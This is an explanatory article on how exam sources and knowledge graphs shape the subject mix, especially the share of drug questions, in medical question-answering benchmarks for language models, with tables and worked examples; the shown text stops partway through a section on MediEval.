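# Subject coverage and pharmacology bias in medical question-answering benchmarks for language models

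## What medical question benchmarks are and what their subject mix means

A medical question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of medical questions with known answers and a rule for scoring a language model's replies. Researchers put the questions to a model and publish the percentage it answers correctly. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, stress that the scoring procedure, like the questions, is fixed in advance, which makes it easy to compare models. Readers often also take the percentage as a sign of how much medicine a model knows, or even of whether patients and doctors could safely consult it.

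Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, looked at the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years. They found that 60% of the studies relied on public benchmarks built from medical exams, most often MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

Medical question benchmarks rarely cover medicine evenly. One may have hundreds of questions about drugs and a handful about anatomy, while another may consist mostly of questions about diagnosis. A benchmark's subject mix is the share of its questions in each area. The mix usually comes from the source of the questions, whether or not anyone considered it.

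### How a multiple-choice score works

Most of the widely used sets are multiple choice. An invented item in the usual form looks like this:

> A 72-year-old woman takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, because of an irregular heartbeat. She arrives at the emergency department vomiting blood, and a test shows that her blood is clotting far too slowly. Besides vitamin K, what should she receive?
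>
> A. Protamine
> B. Prothrombin complex concentrate
> C. Idarucizumab
> D. Platelets

The answer is B, which supplies the clotting factors that warfarin depletes. Protamine and idarucizumab are good wrong options, or "distractors", because they reverse other blood thinners (heparin and dabigatran).

The model receives the text and returns a letter, and a program compares the letter with the answer key. The score, called accuracy, is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. In an October 2026 comparison, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, put all 1,273 MedQA test questions to 28 model configurations. The best of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, answered 1,233 correctly:

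accuracy = 1,233 / 1,273 = 96.86%

Blind guessing among four options would give about 25%.

This simple rule still leaves some choices to the tester. Freyer and colleagues allowed up to ten retries when a reply failed or came back in an unusable form, and counted the answer as wrong if none of them was valid. In early trials of *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 open medical benchmarks, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) found that their program was marking correct answers wrong because of formatting. Some models wrote a whole paragraph when the instructions asked for something short. The team rewrote the grader to accept the letter, the exact text of the option, or both.

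Every question counts the same in this calculation. If half of the questions concern drugs, then half of the available marks do too.

### Questions from exams

Exams are the older source of questions. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, built MedQA from real and practice medical board exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The English part, which is what people normally mean by "MedQA", has 12,723 questions from three websites with question banks for the US licensing exam. The team removed duplicates, deleted one wrong option from each question to leave four, and set aside a random tenth as the test set.

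Nearly all of the English questions are patient cases. In a sample of 100, Jin and colleagues found 98 patient cases and two simple factual questions. A typical case is more than 100 words long and gives the patient's age, symptoms, history and test results. It ends with a question about the most likely diagnosis, best treatment, next test, mechanism of the illness or probable outcome.

*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is much larger than MedQA, with 193,155 questions from AIIMS PG and NEET PG, two entrance exams for postgraduate medical training in India, and from mock tests for them. Its questions are also much shorter, averaging about 13 words. One complete question is "Which drug is a selective COX 2 inhibitor?" (the answer is celecoxib). Each question has one of 21 subject labels, which MedQA's questions lack, so MedMCQA is easier to break down by subject. Pal and colleagues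 kept the real AIIMS questions for the test set, but the answers to that set are not public, so outside researchers often use the NEET questions instead.

In both cases, the exam tradition largely determines which subjects appear and how often. Examiners set that balance with human doctors in mind.

### Questions from knowledge graphs

The other main source is a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between named things. Each fact is a triple made up of a first item, a relation and a second item. In the triple (warfarin, treats, deep vein thrombosis), the relation is "treats". Other relations in medical graphs include "is a symptom of", "is a side effect of" and "is contraindicated in", which means patients with the condition should not take the drug.

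Two such resources come up repeatedly, the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) and PrimeKG. UMLS, a US government resource, joins many medical vocabularies and holds over 3.8 million concepts and 78 million relations between them. PrimeKG is a public graph for biomedical research. It combines 20 sources and describes 17,080 diseases through 4,050,249 links to drugs, proteins, symptoms, anatomy and so on, according to *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025). *Combining LLMs and Knowledge Graphs to Reduce Hallucinations in Question Answering* (2024) reports around 8 million triples for PrimeKG, probably because it counts each link in both directions.

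In *Fact or Guesswork?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned triples from UMLS into 3,000 statements for models to judge true or false. They had a language model pick out the medical terms in existing medical questions, then looked those terms up in UMLS to collect triples, which used about 200 different relations. For each relation, a language model drafted a sentence template, like "X is a contraindicated drug for Y", and human experts checked it. Filling the blanks with a triple's original items gives a true statement, and replacing the second item with another of the same kind gives a false one, such as the claim that codeine is contraindicated in deep vein thrombosis.

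This set also shows how much a score depends on how the questions were written. Li and colleagues made three false statements for every true one, so a program that always answered "false" would score 75%. All four families of general-purpose open models they tested averaged less than that. A score of 70%, which would be far above chance on MedQA, is worse here than always answering "false".

A program can generate thousands of questions from a graph without an examiner, and each triple supplies the answer. The questions can also be limited to one field, as in *MHGraphBench* (2026), which uses only the mental-health portion of PrimeKG. But the answer key is no more reliable than the graph. In *Combining LLMs and Knowledge Graphs*, the expected answer to a question about drugs contraindicated in dermatitis includes hydrocortisone, which doctors commonly prescribe as a cream for dermatitis.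 The link may make sense for some kinds of dermatitis or some ways of taking the drug, but a bare triple can't specify which.

When a benchmark is built from a knowledge graph, its subject mix depends on which triples the graph contains and which of them the builders select, not on an examiner's decision. Medical graphs tend to contain many facts about drugs.

### Three meanings of "topic"

Whether a benchmark has too many questions on one topic depends on what counts as a topic. The word has at least three meanings in this field, and the warfarin question above gets a different label under each.

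The question's *subject*, meaning the branch of medical knowledge it falls under in exams, is pharmacology, because the candidate has to know how warfarin works and which product reverses it.

The question's *specialty*, meaning its field of clinical practice, is less clear, and two careful people could reasonably label it differently. A gastroenterologist would look for the source of the bleeding, a haematologist knows most about the clotting, a cardiologist may have prescribed the warfarin, and an emergency doctor is seeing the patient.

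By *task type*, meaning what the question asks for, it is a treatment question.

Changing the last line changes some of the labels but not others. If the same story ended with a question about which procedure would best find the source of the bleeding, the answer would be endoscopy and the task type would be a test. The question would involve little pharmacology, although the word "warfarin" would still be there.

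Real benchmarks mix these meanings. MedMCQA's 21 labels include subjects such as pharmacology, pathology and anatomy, and specialties such as psychiatry, ophthalmology and paediatrics. A question about the safe dose of lithium, a drug for bipolar disorder, could reasonably be labelled either pharmacology or psychiatry. Counting only the questions labelled pharmacology will therefore tend to miss some questions about drugs.

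A *drug question* is one whose answer depends on knowing a medicine's use, dose, action, interactions or dangers. The original warfarin question is a drug question, but the version about endoscopy is not.

### When a subject mix is a fault

*Pharmacology bias* means a share of drug questions larger than the benchmark's stated purpose justifies, so judging it requires knowing what the benchmark is supposed to measure as well as how many of its questions concern drugs. For example, a set in which 80% of the questions concern drugs may be about right for testing a program that checks prescriptions, but it is badly lopsided if the developer of a general medical chatbot quotes the score as evidence of "medical knowledge".

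Psychologists and exam designers use the term *content validity* for the degree to which a test's questions represent the field it is supposed to measure. If 45 of the 50 questions on a written driving test were about parking, a candidate could score 90% while missing every question about speed limits and right of way. Even if each question were fair and correctly marked, the score would be decent evidence of what the candidate knows about parking but very weak evidence of what they know about driving. The test would be fine if it were presented as a test of parking.

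Alaa and colleagues give a real example from psychology, the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire from the 1960s that measures how severe a person's depression is. A 1982 review compared it with the nine criteria for depression in the psychiatric manual of the time. The questionnaire covered six of them well, only partly covered changes in sleep and eating, and left out agitation. A patient whose depression showed mainly as agitation might answer every question honestly and still get a misleadingly low score.

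Alaa and colleagues argue that medicine is unusually well suited to the same check because it already has detailed catalogues of diseases, drugs and procedures to compare a test with. They compared MedQA with hospital notes and found that MedQA overrepresents diagnosis at the expense of treatment, so a benchmark can also underrepresent drug questions.

### Where scores stand

When Jin and colleagues released MedQA in 2020, the best system they tried got 36.7% of the English test questions right. Six years later, the leading models score above 96%. In the comparison by Freyer and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.86% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 96.78%. That is a difference of one question, too small to be meaningful in a test of this size.

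A benchmark is saturated when good models all score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. The *MedQA* leaderboard run by Vals AI, an independent company that tests models, was saturated by April 2026. Almost all recent models scored over 95%, so the company archived the benchmark and stopped running it on new releases.

Models still have some room to improve on MedMCQA. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested fourteen models in September 2026 and found a best score of 83.8%, against about 90% for strong human candidates. Newer models would probably score somewhat higher, since the best MedQA score in the same paper was 94.7%, about two points below what Freyer and colleagues measured with newer models.

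High scores also depend on the multiple-choice format. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options and asked twelve of the models for free-text answers, average accuracy on three exam-style question sets fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. McKinney and colleagues report that researchers increasingly consider tests like MedQA insufficient for judging whether a model is ready for clinical use.

An overall score also doesn't show where the errors fall. GPT-6.1 Sol missed 40 of the 1,273 questions. Those errors could be spread across all of medicine, or they could, in principle, be every question in a subject that has only 40. The score is 96.86% either way, but a doctor deciding what to ask the model would want to know which is true. A subject with no questions can't affect the score, however badly the model handles it.

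We would learn little more about these models from a gain of another point or two on MedQA. It matters more which subjects the questions cover, and what we can infer about a model from its score when most of the questions come from a few subjects.

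## How exam sources fix the subject mix

Exam boards decide the subject mix of a medical exam before anyone writes a question. Researchers who turn the exam into a benchmark inherit that mix, then change it, often without meaning to, as they collect, clean and split the questions.

### From blueprint to exam paper

The starting point is a blueprint, a written plan that fixes what share of the test each subject gets. The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which doctors take in three parts called Steps, has a public one. USMLE's *Step 1 Exam Content* covers the first part, a test of basic science, and sorts the same questions in several ways at once. By organ system, the heart and blood vessels get 7–11%. By task, 60–70% of the questions call for applying basic science and 20–25% for diagnosis. The third sorting is by discipline, meaning the traditional subjects of medical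 school:

| Discipline | Share of Step 1 questions |
|---|---|
| Pathology | 45–55% |
| Physiology | 30–40% |
| Nutrition | 15–20% |
| Gross anatomy and embryology | 10–20% |
| Microbiology | 10–20% |
| **Pharmacology** | **10–20%** |
| Behavioural sciences | 10–15% |
| Biochemistry | 5–15% |
| Histology and cell biology | 5–15% |
| Immunology | 5–15% |
| Genetics | 5–10% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many questions count under more than one discipline. The lower ends of the ranges sum to 150% and the upper ends to 245%, so the average question has roughly 1.5 to 2.5 labels. A pharmacology share of 10–20% therefore means that 10–20% of questions involve pharmacology, often along with another discipline.

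Committees of medical school teachers, researchers and practising doctors write the questions. An exam board normally keeps finished questions in a bank and assembles each version of the exam from it to fit the blueprint's ranges, so candidates who sit different versions get comparable coverage. The ranges apply only to the assembled exam, so the bank can hold far more questions on one subject than the blueprint calls for.

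The ranges also change over time. An older outline, USMLE's *Content Description*, lists pharmacology at 16–23%, while a sample of USMLE's *Step 1 Score Report* (2022) lists it at 15–22%. A benchmark built from old questions therefore follows the older ranges.

### Whether MedQA follows the USMLE outline

MedQA's English questions are in the style of the USMLE, but this does not guarantee that 10–20% of them involve pharmacology. Jin and colleagues collected questions that were free online and set no quota for any subject. MedQA has 12,723 questions and a Step 2 exam has at most 318, so MedQA is much more like a question bank than a single exam.

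MedQA also mixes questions from different USMLE Steps. In a sample of 1,000 training questions, *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) counts 552 from Step 1 and 448 from Steps 2 and 3. *Second Opinion Matters* (2025) reports a similar balance in a sample of 500, with 264 from Step 1.

The later Steps have a different blueprint. USMLE's *Step 2 CK Exam Content* has no pharmacology discipline. It divides the exam by clinical field, with general medicine the largest at 55–65%, and also by task. Choosing drug treatment ("pharmacotherapy") makes up 8–12% of the questions, diagnosis 16–20%, and laboratory and diagnostic tests 13–17%.

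These figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose that 55% of MedQA followed the current Step 1 outline and the other 45% followed the Step 2 outline:

low end: 0.55 × 10% + 0.45 × 8% ≈ 9%

high end: 0.55 × 20% + 0.45 × 12% ≈ 16%

Finding the true share of drug questions requires counting them, because the share could well lie outside that range. Step 2 has a separate "mixed management" category, worth 12–16%, which presumably includes some decisions about drugs. Step 3 has its own outline, and many of MedQA's questions date from years when the Step 1 range for pharmacology was higher.

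### How cleaning and splitting change the mix

Most text benchmarks leave out questions that depend on pictures. Pal and colleagues removed questions with images or tables from MedMCQA. Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Karimi and colleagues (2025) removed questions with X-rays or microscope slides from *PersianMedQA*, a set of Iranian exam questions. Radiology, dermatology and pathology probably lose the most questions this way, while a question about a dose doesn't need a picture. If a 100-question paper has 15 pharmacology questions and the builder deletes 20 picture questions from other subjects, pharmacology's share rises from 15% to almost 19%.

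Keyword filters can also remove relevant questions. Pal and colleagues deleted questions that contained "equation", "India", "graph" or "map", among other words. That must have removed some questions about Indian public health programmes, which Indian doctors need to know about.

Filtering for difficulty can instead reduce pharmacology's share of a benchmark. Some builders discard questions that current models already answer correctly, which removes proportionally more questions from the subjects models find easiest. In PersianMedQA, most models scored highest on pharmacology. If a set has 100 pharmacology questions and 900 others, and a model gets 90% of the pharmacology questions and 75% of the rest right, keeping only its errors leaves 10 pharmacology questions out of 235. The subject's share falls from 10% to about 4%.

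The last step is to split the questions into training and test sets. Jin and colleagues split MedQA at random, which roughly preserves the shares of large subjects. If a subject makes up 15% of the whole dataset, about 190 of the 1,273 test questions will belong to it, give or take a dozen. A subject that makes up 0.5% will have about six, but could easily have three. Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting within each year and field. Pal and colleagues split MedMCQA by exam, so the subject mix can differ between sets.

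### MedMCQA's subjects

The 6,150 questions in MedMCQA's test set break down as follows, according to *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*:

| Label | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dental | 1,203 | 19.6% |
| Unknown | 682 | 11.1% |
| Gynaecology and obstetrics | 532 | 8.7% |
| Surgery | 501 | 8.1% |
| Physiology | 388 | 6.3% |
| Medicine | 372 | 6.0% |
| Biochemistry | 352 | 5.7% |
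| **Pharmacology** | **317** | **5.2%** |
| Pathology | 305 | 5.0% |
| Anatomy | 259 | 4.2% |
| Social and preventive medicine | 243 | 4.0% |
| Paediatrics | 190 | 3.1% |
| Ophthalmology | 177 | 2.9% |
| Microbiology | 167 | 2.7% |
| Forensic medicine | 132 | 2.1% |
| Radiology | 119 | 1.9% |
| Ear, nose and throat | 86 | 1.4% |
| Skin | 60 | 1.0% |
| Anaesthesia | 59 | 1.0% |
| Psychiatry | 6 | 0.1% |
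| Orthopaedics | 0 | 0% |

Pharmacology ranks eighth by number of questions, or seventh without "Unknown", which is included in MedMCQA's advertised total of 21 subjects. The 20 labels in use average about 308 questions each, and pharmacology is almost exactly at that average. Its share isn't comparable with the USMLE's 10–20%, because each MedMCQA question has only one label.

Dentistry has nearly four times as many questions as pharmacology. An entrance exam for doctors would be unlikely to give a fifth of its marks to dentistry, so the most likely explanation is that the collection also includes exam papers for dental candidates. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* nevertheless classifies the whole set as "Medical Diagnosis".

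At the other end, psychiatry has six questions. Pal and colleagues' best early model got its highest test score in psychiatry, at 67%, or four right answers out of six.

The test set is only 3% of MedMCQA, and other parts have a different subject mix. A 500-question sample in *Second Opinion Matters* has 158 dental questions (32%), 28 on pharmacology (5.6%) and one on orthopaedics. The test set has no orthopaedics questions, so the sample must come from another part, probably the NEET questions that outside researchers often use. If the sample is representative, nearly a third of the questions behind the usual MedMCQA score are on dentistry.

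The pharmacology label also misses many questions about drugs. Pal and colleagues sorted the answers to a sample of the NEET questions by type and found that 22.5% were names of medicines and 11.2% were doses. Together these make up a third of the answers, about six times the share of questions labelled pharmacology. The dose figure seems high and may include other quantities, but the share of medicine names alone is still far larger than the share of questions labelled pharmacology.

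### A mix set by a ministry

PersianMedQA has 20,785 questions from 14 years of Iran's national exams for entry to specialist training. The Ministry of Health sets the distribution, and Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues describe what it looks like in a typical exam:

| Specialty | Questions per exam |
|---|---|
| Paediatrics | about 26 |
| Surgery | about 24 |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | about 18 |
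| Infectious disease | about 10 |
| Pathology | about 9 |
| Each of 18 others, including cardiology, neurology and psychiatry | 2 to 8 |

Pharmacology is one of the 18 other subjects. Its share of an exam could be from about 1% to 6%, depending on how many questions the rest have. Paediatrics has at least three times, and possibly 13 times, as many questions as pharmacology.

This subject mix is reasonable for choosing future specialists, since any doctor in a general hospital will meet sick children, surgical emergencies and women in labour. Treating these patients also involves prescribing, so some of the questions labelled paediatrics or infectious disease must test drug knowledge, as in MedMCQA. But the ministry did not choose the mix to measure what a language model knows about drugs. The test set of 5,236 questions gives plenty of evidence about paediatrics, but perhaps as few as 50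 of the questions are labelled pharmacology.

A national exam also reflects the country's own medical practice. One PersianMedQA question is about protecting a 13-year-old with a dog bite against tetanus. The official answer is a vaccine plus ready-made antibodies, because Iranian children normally have their last routine dose at about six. Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues note that Western guidelines would often recommend the vaccine alone. The models they tested answered 3–10% of questions correctly only in the original Persian, and the researchers attribute many of these cases to local practice that the English translation obscured.

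### Pharmacists' exams as medical tests

Some medical benchmarks take their drug questions from exams for another profession. FrenchMedMCQA comes from exams for a French specialist diploma in pharmacy, although its full title presents it as a dataset for the medical domain. Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues list it with other non-English medical datasets without mentioning pharmacy. A model's score on it fairly measures how well the model would do on French pharmacy exams, but is clearly biased toward pharmacology as a measure of its medical knowledge in French.

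HEAD-QA is a milder case. It uses Spanish exams for specialist training in six fields: medicine, nursing, psychology, biology, chemistry and pharmacology. CareQA uses more recent exams from the same system. In the Medmarks suite, models averaged 82.5% on CareQA, against 78.4% on MedQA and 65.6% on MedMCQA. Warner and colleagues took the high CareQA score as a sign that models handle general knowledge well. They may be right, but an average over six fields doesn't show which ones the models do well in.

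*KorMedMCQA* (2024) combines Korean licensing exams for doctors, nurses, pharmacists and dentists. Pharmacists' exams supply 1,817 of its 7,469 questions, or 24%. Not all of those are drug questions in the sense used here, because the pharmacists' syllabus has 20 subjects, including microbiology, immunology, synthetic chemistry, drug manufacturing and pharmacy law. The dataset keeps the four professions separate, so researchers can report results for the doctors' questions alone.

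Chinese evaluations also use pharmacist exams. In *SafeMed-R1*, Ding, Bian and colleagues (2026) tested a medical model on four groups of Chinese exam questions, one of which has separate tracks for physicians, pharmacists and nurses. They report an average of 79.6% under the heading of clinical capability. If the four groups are weighted equally, and the three tracks are too, the pharmacist track has a twelfth of the weight in that average. This seems easy to defend, since they present the model partly as a safe adviser on medication, but it would be harder to justify in a score for diagnostic skill.

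### The six medical parts of MMLU

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a general language-model test covering 57 subjects. Researchers commonly use six of them as a medical benchmark: anatomy, clinical knowledge, professional medicine, medical genetics, college medicine and college biology. None of the six is pharmacology. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, count 1,242 questions across the six, 1,089 of them for testing.

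Students collected the questions from free online sources, and no exam board planned the six parts as a set, so this gap doesn't reflect a medical judgement. Genetics has its own part, although it accounts for only 5–10% of USMLE Step 1, while pharmacology, with twice that share, has none. The benchmark surely includes some drug questions, because its sources included USMLE questions, but they aren't scored separately.

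People still describe the six parts as if they were a clinical exam. *MedMASLab* (2026), which uses them to test groups of cooperating models, says that each item centres on a patient scenario and tests practical clinical reasoning. However, its sample question, "A 'dished face' profile is often associated with?", contains no patient scenario.

### Whether an expert's blueprint suits a model

An exam blueprint has an advantage over a mix that nobody chose, because experienced doctors decided which subjects matter and how much, and boards keep revising those decisions. The result works well for human candidates. But an exam has room for only a few hundred questions, so its score is useful only if performance on them predicts performance on everything the exam leaves out.

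Human doctors who can answer advanced questions usually know the basics too, because they have been through similar courses and have similar gaps. A graduate who can choose the right antibiotic for a kidney infection almost certainly knows what kidneys do, so an examiner can skip the easier question. A question that every candidate answers correctly also doesn't help separate those who should pass from those who shouldn't. Examiners therefore have good reason to ask about what a trained person might not know.

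Licensing exams also rely on other checks. The Step 2 outline gives 0% weight to history-taking and physical examination because Steps 1 and 3 cover those skills. Passing Step 2 is meant to show that someone can practise under supervision. A benchmark made from the same questions has the same omissions, without the other exams or supervision to make up for them.

Models can also have weaknesses that examiners have no reason to test for. Griot and colleagues cite an experiment by Gallifant and colleagues in which swapping drugs' generic names for brand names, or the reverse, lowered models' scores by up to 10%. A pharmacology section that followed its blueprint exactly could still miss this weakness, because an exam board would see little point in asking the same question under both names.

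A right answer from a model doesn't mean the same thing as one from a doctor. Griot and colleagues invented an organ, the Glianorex, which nobody could have studied, and had two language models write textbooks about it and then exam-style questions. Two physicians answered 100 of the questions and each scored 27%, about what guessing would give. The language models tested averaged 64%. Because language models wrote the questions, the wording may have contained clues that a careful exam committee would have removed, but the physicians who checked the questions rated their quality close to that of real board exams.

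The answer options in real exam questions also contain clues. When Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues hid the questions and showed Gemini 2.5 Flash only the four options, it chose correctly 35.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In medical ethics the figure was 46.8%, apparently because options that mention informed consent or patient autonomy tend to be right. A model that knows nothing about a subject may therefore get a middling score that looks like partial knowledge, whereas a physician's score would usually make the ignorance obvious. The model's score from such clues also varies by subject.

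The exam blueprint is good evidence of what doctors consider important, but much weaker evidence of where a model is likely to fail. To find that out, a benchmark's builders would have to study models' errors, including errors on questions too easy for any exam board to ask.

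## How knowledge graphs produce drug-heavy question sets

A program generates the questions in a knowledge-graph benchmark, using only facts stored as triples. The builder chooses a graph and the relations to use, samples triples, fits them into sentence templates, makes false options and filters out bad questions. No exam board sets the subject mix, and the builder doesn't have to decide how much pharmacology to test, but nearly every step can raise the share of drug questions.

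### Choosing a graph

Drug data is plentiful and well organised. Bonner, Barrett and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Biomedical Datasets Relating to Drug Discovery*, describe numerous carefully curated public databases, many run by governments and international agencies. They suggest that researchers in the field sometimes have too much data.

The search for new uses for existing drugs, called drug repurposing, also gives researchers a strong reason to join these databases. In *Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine*, Chandak, Huang and Zitnik (2023) note that work on knowledge graphs still focuses on drug repurposing. To build their graph, PrimeKG, they took about 2.7 million drug-interaction records from the DrugBank database and about 200,000 links between drugs and side effects from the SIDER database, though many of the side-effect links did not reach the finished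 graph. For symptoms, they relied mainly on the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of abnormalities found in diseases, which supplied about 218,000 links.

Chandak and colleagues did not turn much of the clinical knowledge they collected into triples. They copied descriptions of 2,227 conditions from the Mayo Clinic's website, covering symptoms, causes, risk factors, complications, prevention and when to see a doctor. All of this stayed as free text attached to each disease, so a program that turns triples into questions skips it.

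PrimeKG also has no category for operations, diagnostic tests or talking therapies. Its ten categories include drugs, diseases, proteins and environmental exposures, so drugs are the only treatments it can link to a disease. One example in the paper is Hurler syndrome, a rare inherited disease. The attached text names a stem cell transplant as the treatment of choice and also mentions laronidase, a replacement enzyme. A PrimeKG triple could include laronidase but not the transplant, so a question generated from it would leave out the main treatment.

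*ReGraM* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured PrimeKG's coverage of medical questions for a system that answers them by looking up facts in the graph. Coverage was 68.1% for questions on drugs and therapy, but only 15.7% for questions on diseases and symptoms. Some of that gap may come from how the system matched words in the questions to items in the graph. PrimeKG contains many symptoms, but under technical names that patients and exam writers often don't use.

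### Choosing relations

PrimeKG has 30 relations. The table below gives row counts for the three largest and for those most relevant to patients, with drug relations in bold. "Phenotype" is PrimeKG's word for a symptom, sign or side effect. An indication is an accepted use of a drug, and off-label use means prescribing it for a use the regulator has not approved.

| Relation | Rows | Share |
|---|---|---|
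| Anatomy–protein (present) | 3,036,406 | 37.5% |
| **Drug–drug** | 2,672,628 | 33.0% |
| Protein–protein | 642,150 | 7.9% |
| Disease–phenotype (present) | 300,634 | 3.7% |
| **Drug–phenotype** | 129,568 | 1.6% |
| Disease–disease | 64,388 | 0.8% |
| **Drug–disease (contraindication)** | 61,350 | 0.8% |
| **Drug–protein** | 51,306 | 0.6% |
| **Drug–disease (indication)** | 18,776 | 0.2% |
| **Drug–disease (off-label use)** | 5,136 | 0.1% |
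| Exposure–disease | 4,608 | 0.1% |
| Disease–phenotype (absent) | 2,386 | <0.1% |
| 18 others | 1,111,162 | 13.7% |
| Total | 8,100,498 | 100% |

The total is twice the 4,050,249 links that the paper advertises because each one appears in both directions, which doesn't affect the shares.

In PrimeKG, contraindications outnumber indications by more than three to one. The paper's description of its sources reverses this, listing 26,698 indications and 8,642 contraindications, but that appears to be a mistake. The extract of the finished graph used in *MHGraphBench* also has more than twice as many contraindications as indications. A benchmark builder who samples from PrimeKG will therefore get more questions about who should avoid a drug than about what to prescribe.

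The largest relation records which proteins are present in which tissues. Few doctors need to know this, so the builder of a medical benchmark will probably drop it, along with most of the other molecular relations. The builder is more likely to keep the drug relations, because they make questions with clear answers. For example, a single triple is enough to produce the question "Is propranolol contraindicated in asthma?" and its answer, yes.

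Questions about symptoms are harder to reduce to a triple. A cough is a symptom of dozens of diseases, and a doctor wants to know which is most likely in a particular patient. That depends on the patient's age, how long the cough has lasted, whether there is a fever and which infections are going around. Examining a swollen abdomen, or deciding whether someone with chest pain can safely go home, is even harder to write as a triple.

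Question sets differ widely in how many knowledge-graph relations they use. Li and colleagues used about 200 from UMLS for their true-or-false statements, while *MHGraphBench* uses seven from PrimeKG.

### Sampling triples

Suppose a program picks triples at random, with every triple equally likely, and writes one question from each triple that survives the later steps. The expected share of questions from a relation *r* is:

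share of *r* = (N of *r* × a of *r*) / (sum of N × a over all relations)

N is the number of triples with that relation, and a is the relation's acceptance rate, the fraction of its sampled triples that become usable questions.

If every relation has the same acceptance rate, the rates cancel out and only the counts matter. PrimeKG's six drug relations have 2,938,764 rows between them:

drug share = 2,938,764 / 8,100,498 = 36.3%

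The builder could instead take the same number of questions from each relation. The drug share would then be 6 out of 30, or 20%.

These figures assume that the builder keeps all 30 relations, including the molecular ones. A medical benchmark might more plausibly keep the nine that link a drug or a disease to another drug or disease, a phenotype or an exposure. Five of those nine are drug relations, and the results look very different:

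| Relations kept | Drug share, uniform sampling | Drug share, equal quotas |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 36.3% | 20.0% |
| The nine clinical relations | 88.6% | 55.6% |
| The same nine without drug–drug | 36.6% | 50.0% |

With the nine clinical relations, uniform sampling produces a benchmark in which 89% of the questions are about drugs, and most of the questions are about interactions between two drugs. Removing the drug-interaction relation lowers the drug share to 37%.

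Equal quotas can also raise the share of drug questions, as the last row shows. They give every relation the same weight, so the result depends on how finely the graph's builders divided each area of medicine. Chandak and colleagues split the links between drugs and diseases into indications, contraindications and off-label uses, so these links get three quotas, while all the symptoms that diseases cause share one.

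Uniform sampling also favours individual items with many links. By PrimeKG's counts, the average drug has about 353 links, compared with 20 for a disease and 17 for a phenotype. A drug with 700 links is ten times as likely to appear as one with 70, whether or not doctors prescribe it more often. Nearly all of the average drug's links are drug interactions, and without them it would have about 17, similar to a phenotype.

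Some of these numbers change in a newer graph from the group behind PrimeKG, described in *OptimusKG*. It has 21.8 million links, and Vittor, Noori and colleagues explain that its balance reflects the databases that went into it. The biggest change is in the links between diseases and genes, which number 9.7 million, up from about 80,000 in PrimeKG. As a result, drug relations make up only 6.6% of the new graph. But a builder who keeps only the clinical relations, as in the second row of the table, discards those gene links, and the drug share is then 87.5%, almost the same as in PrimeKG.

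The drug–drug links that tilt a benchmark toward pharmacology can be useful for other purposes. *Bridging the computational-experimental gap*, a study that looks for existing drugs to treat Alzheimer's disease, counts PrimeKG's large share of these links as an advantage over three other graphs.

### Templates, false options and filters

The next step is to turn the triple into a question. Drug relations usually read well in a fixed template, such as "Which of these drugs is contraindicated in asthma?", but vaguer relations don't. A template for "is related to" might ask which condition is related to bronchitis, and a careful doctor could defend several of the answers.

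Wrong options are also easier to find for drugs. The program can swap in another drug from the same class, or one that treats a similar disease. It can also ask how a drug and a disease are linked, with indication, contraindication and off-label use as the answer options.

For symptom questions, the program has to find a symptom that a disease does *not* cause, which graphs rarely record. PrimeKG has 300,634 rows for phenotypes present in a disease and only 2,386 for absent ones, a ratio of about 126 to 1. Bonner and colleagues warn that negative findings are underrepresented in biomedical sources generally. If the graph has no link between a disease and fever, either the disease doesn't cause fever or nobody entered the link.

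The same problem affects drugs when a program treats a missing link as a "no". *MHGraphBench* does this for some of its questions, but cautions that a missing link isn't evidence that the claim is false in the real world. Drugs at least have many documented contraindications.

Filters then remove questions that are wrong or ambiguous. In *MedKGEval*, Yu, Ying and colleagues (2026) needed two filters to make realistic patients from a graph. One removed impossible combinations, such as a man with an ovarian cyst. The other favoured symptoms that point to a particular disease, such as Koplik spots, which are white spots inside the mouth typical of measles. A headache or tiredness would often fail this second filter.

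The formula shows how much this can matter. Suppose a builder keeps only PrimeKG's indications, contraindications and present phenotypes. The two drug relations have 80,126 of the 380,760 rows, or 21%. Now suppose that 80% of the drug triples become usable questions, but only 20% of the symptom triples do, because so many symptoms fit more than one of the diseases offered as options:

drug share = (80,126 × 0.8) / (80,126 × 0.8 + 300,634 × 0.2) ≈ 52%

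The two acceptance rates are invented, but with rates like these, a filter meant only to remove ambiguous questions would more than double the share of questions about drugs.

Accepting only triples with published support could have the opposite effect, removing proportionally more drug questions than symptom questions. Vittor and colleagues had an AI research agent search the scientific literature for evidence on a sample of their graph's links. It found some support for 90% of the links from the phenotypes they sampled, but for only 69% of those from the drugs. Of the 135 drug links without support, 118 were interactions between two drugs. These links aren't necessarily wrong, as Vittor and colleagues think that results often reach databases before anyone discusses them in a paper.

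### MediEval

*MediEval* (Qu and Färber, 2025) gives enough detail to trace these effects through a real benchmark. It tests whether a model can tell if a medical statement is true and, separately, if a particular patient's record supports it.

The patients come from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of anonymised US hospital records. Each hospital stay has coded lists of diagnoses, procedures and medicines, and a written discharge summary. Qu and Färber's program translates the codes into UMLS concepts and looks for relations between them, while the model being tested reads extracts from the summary.

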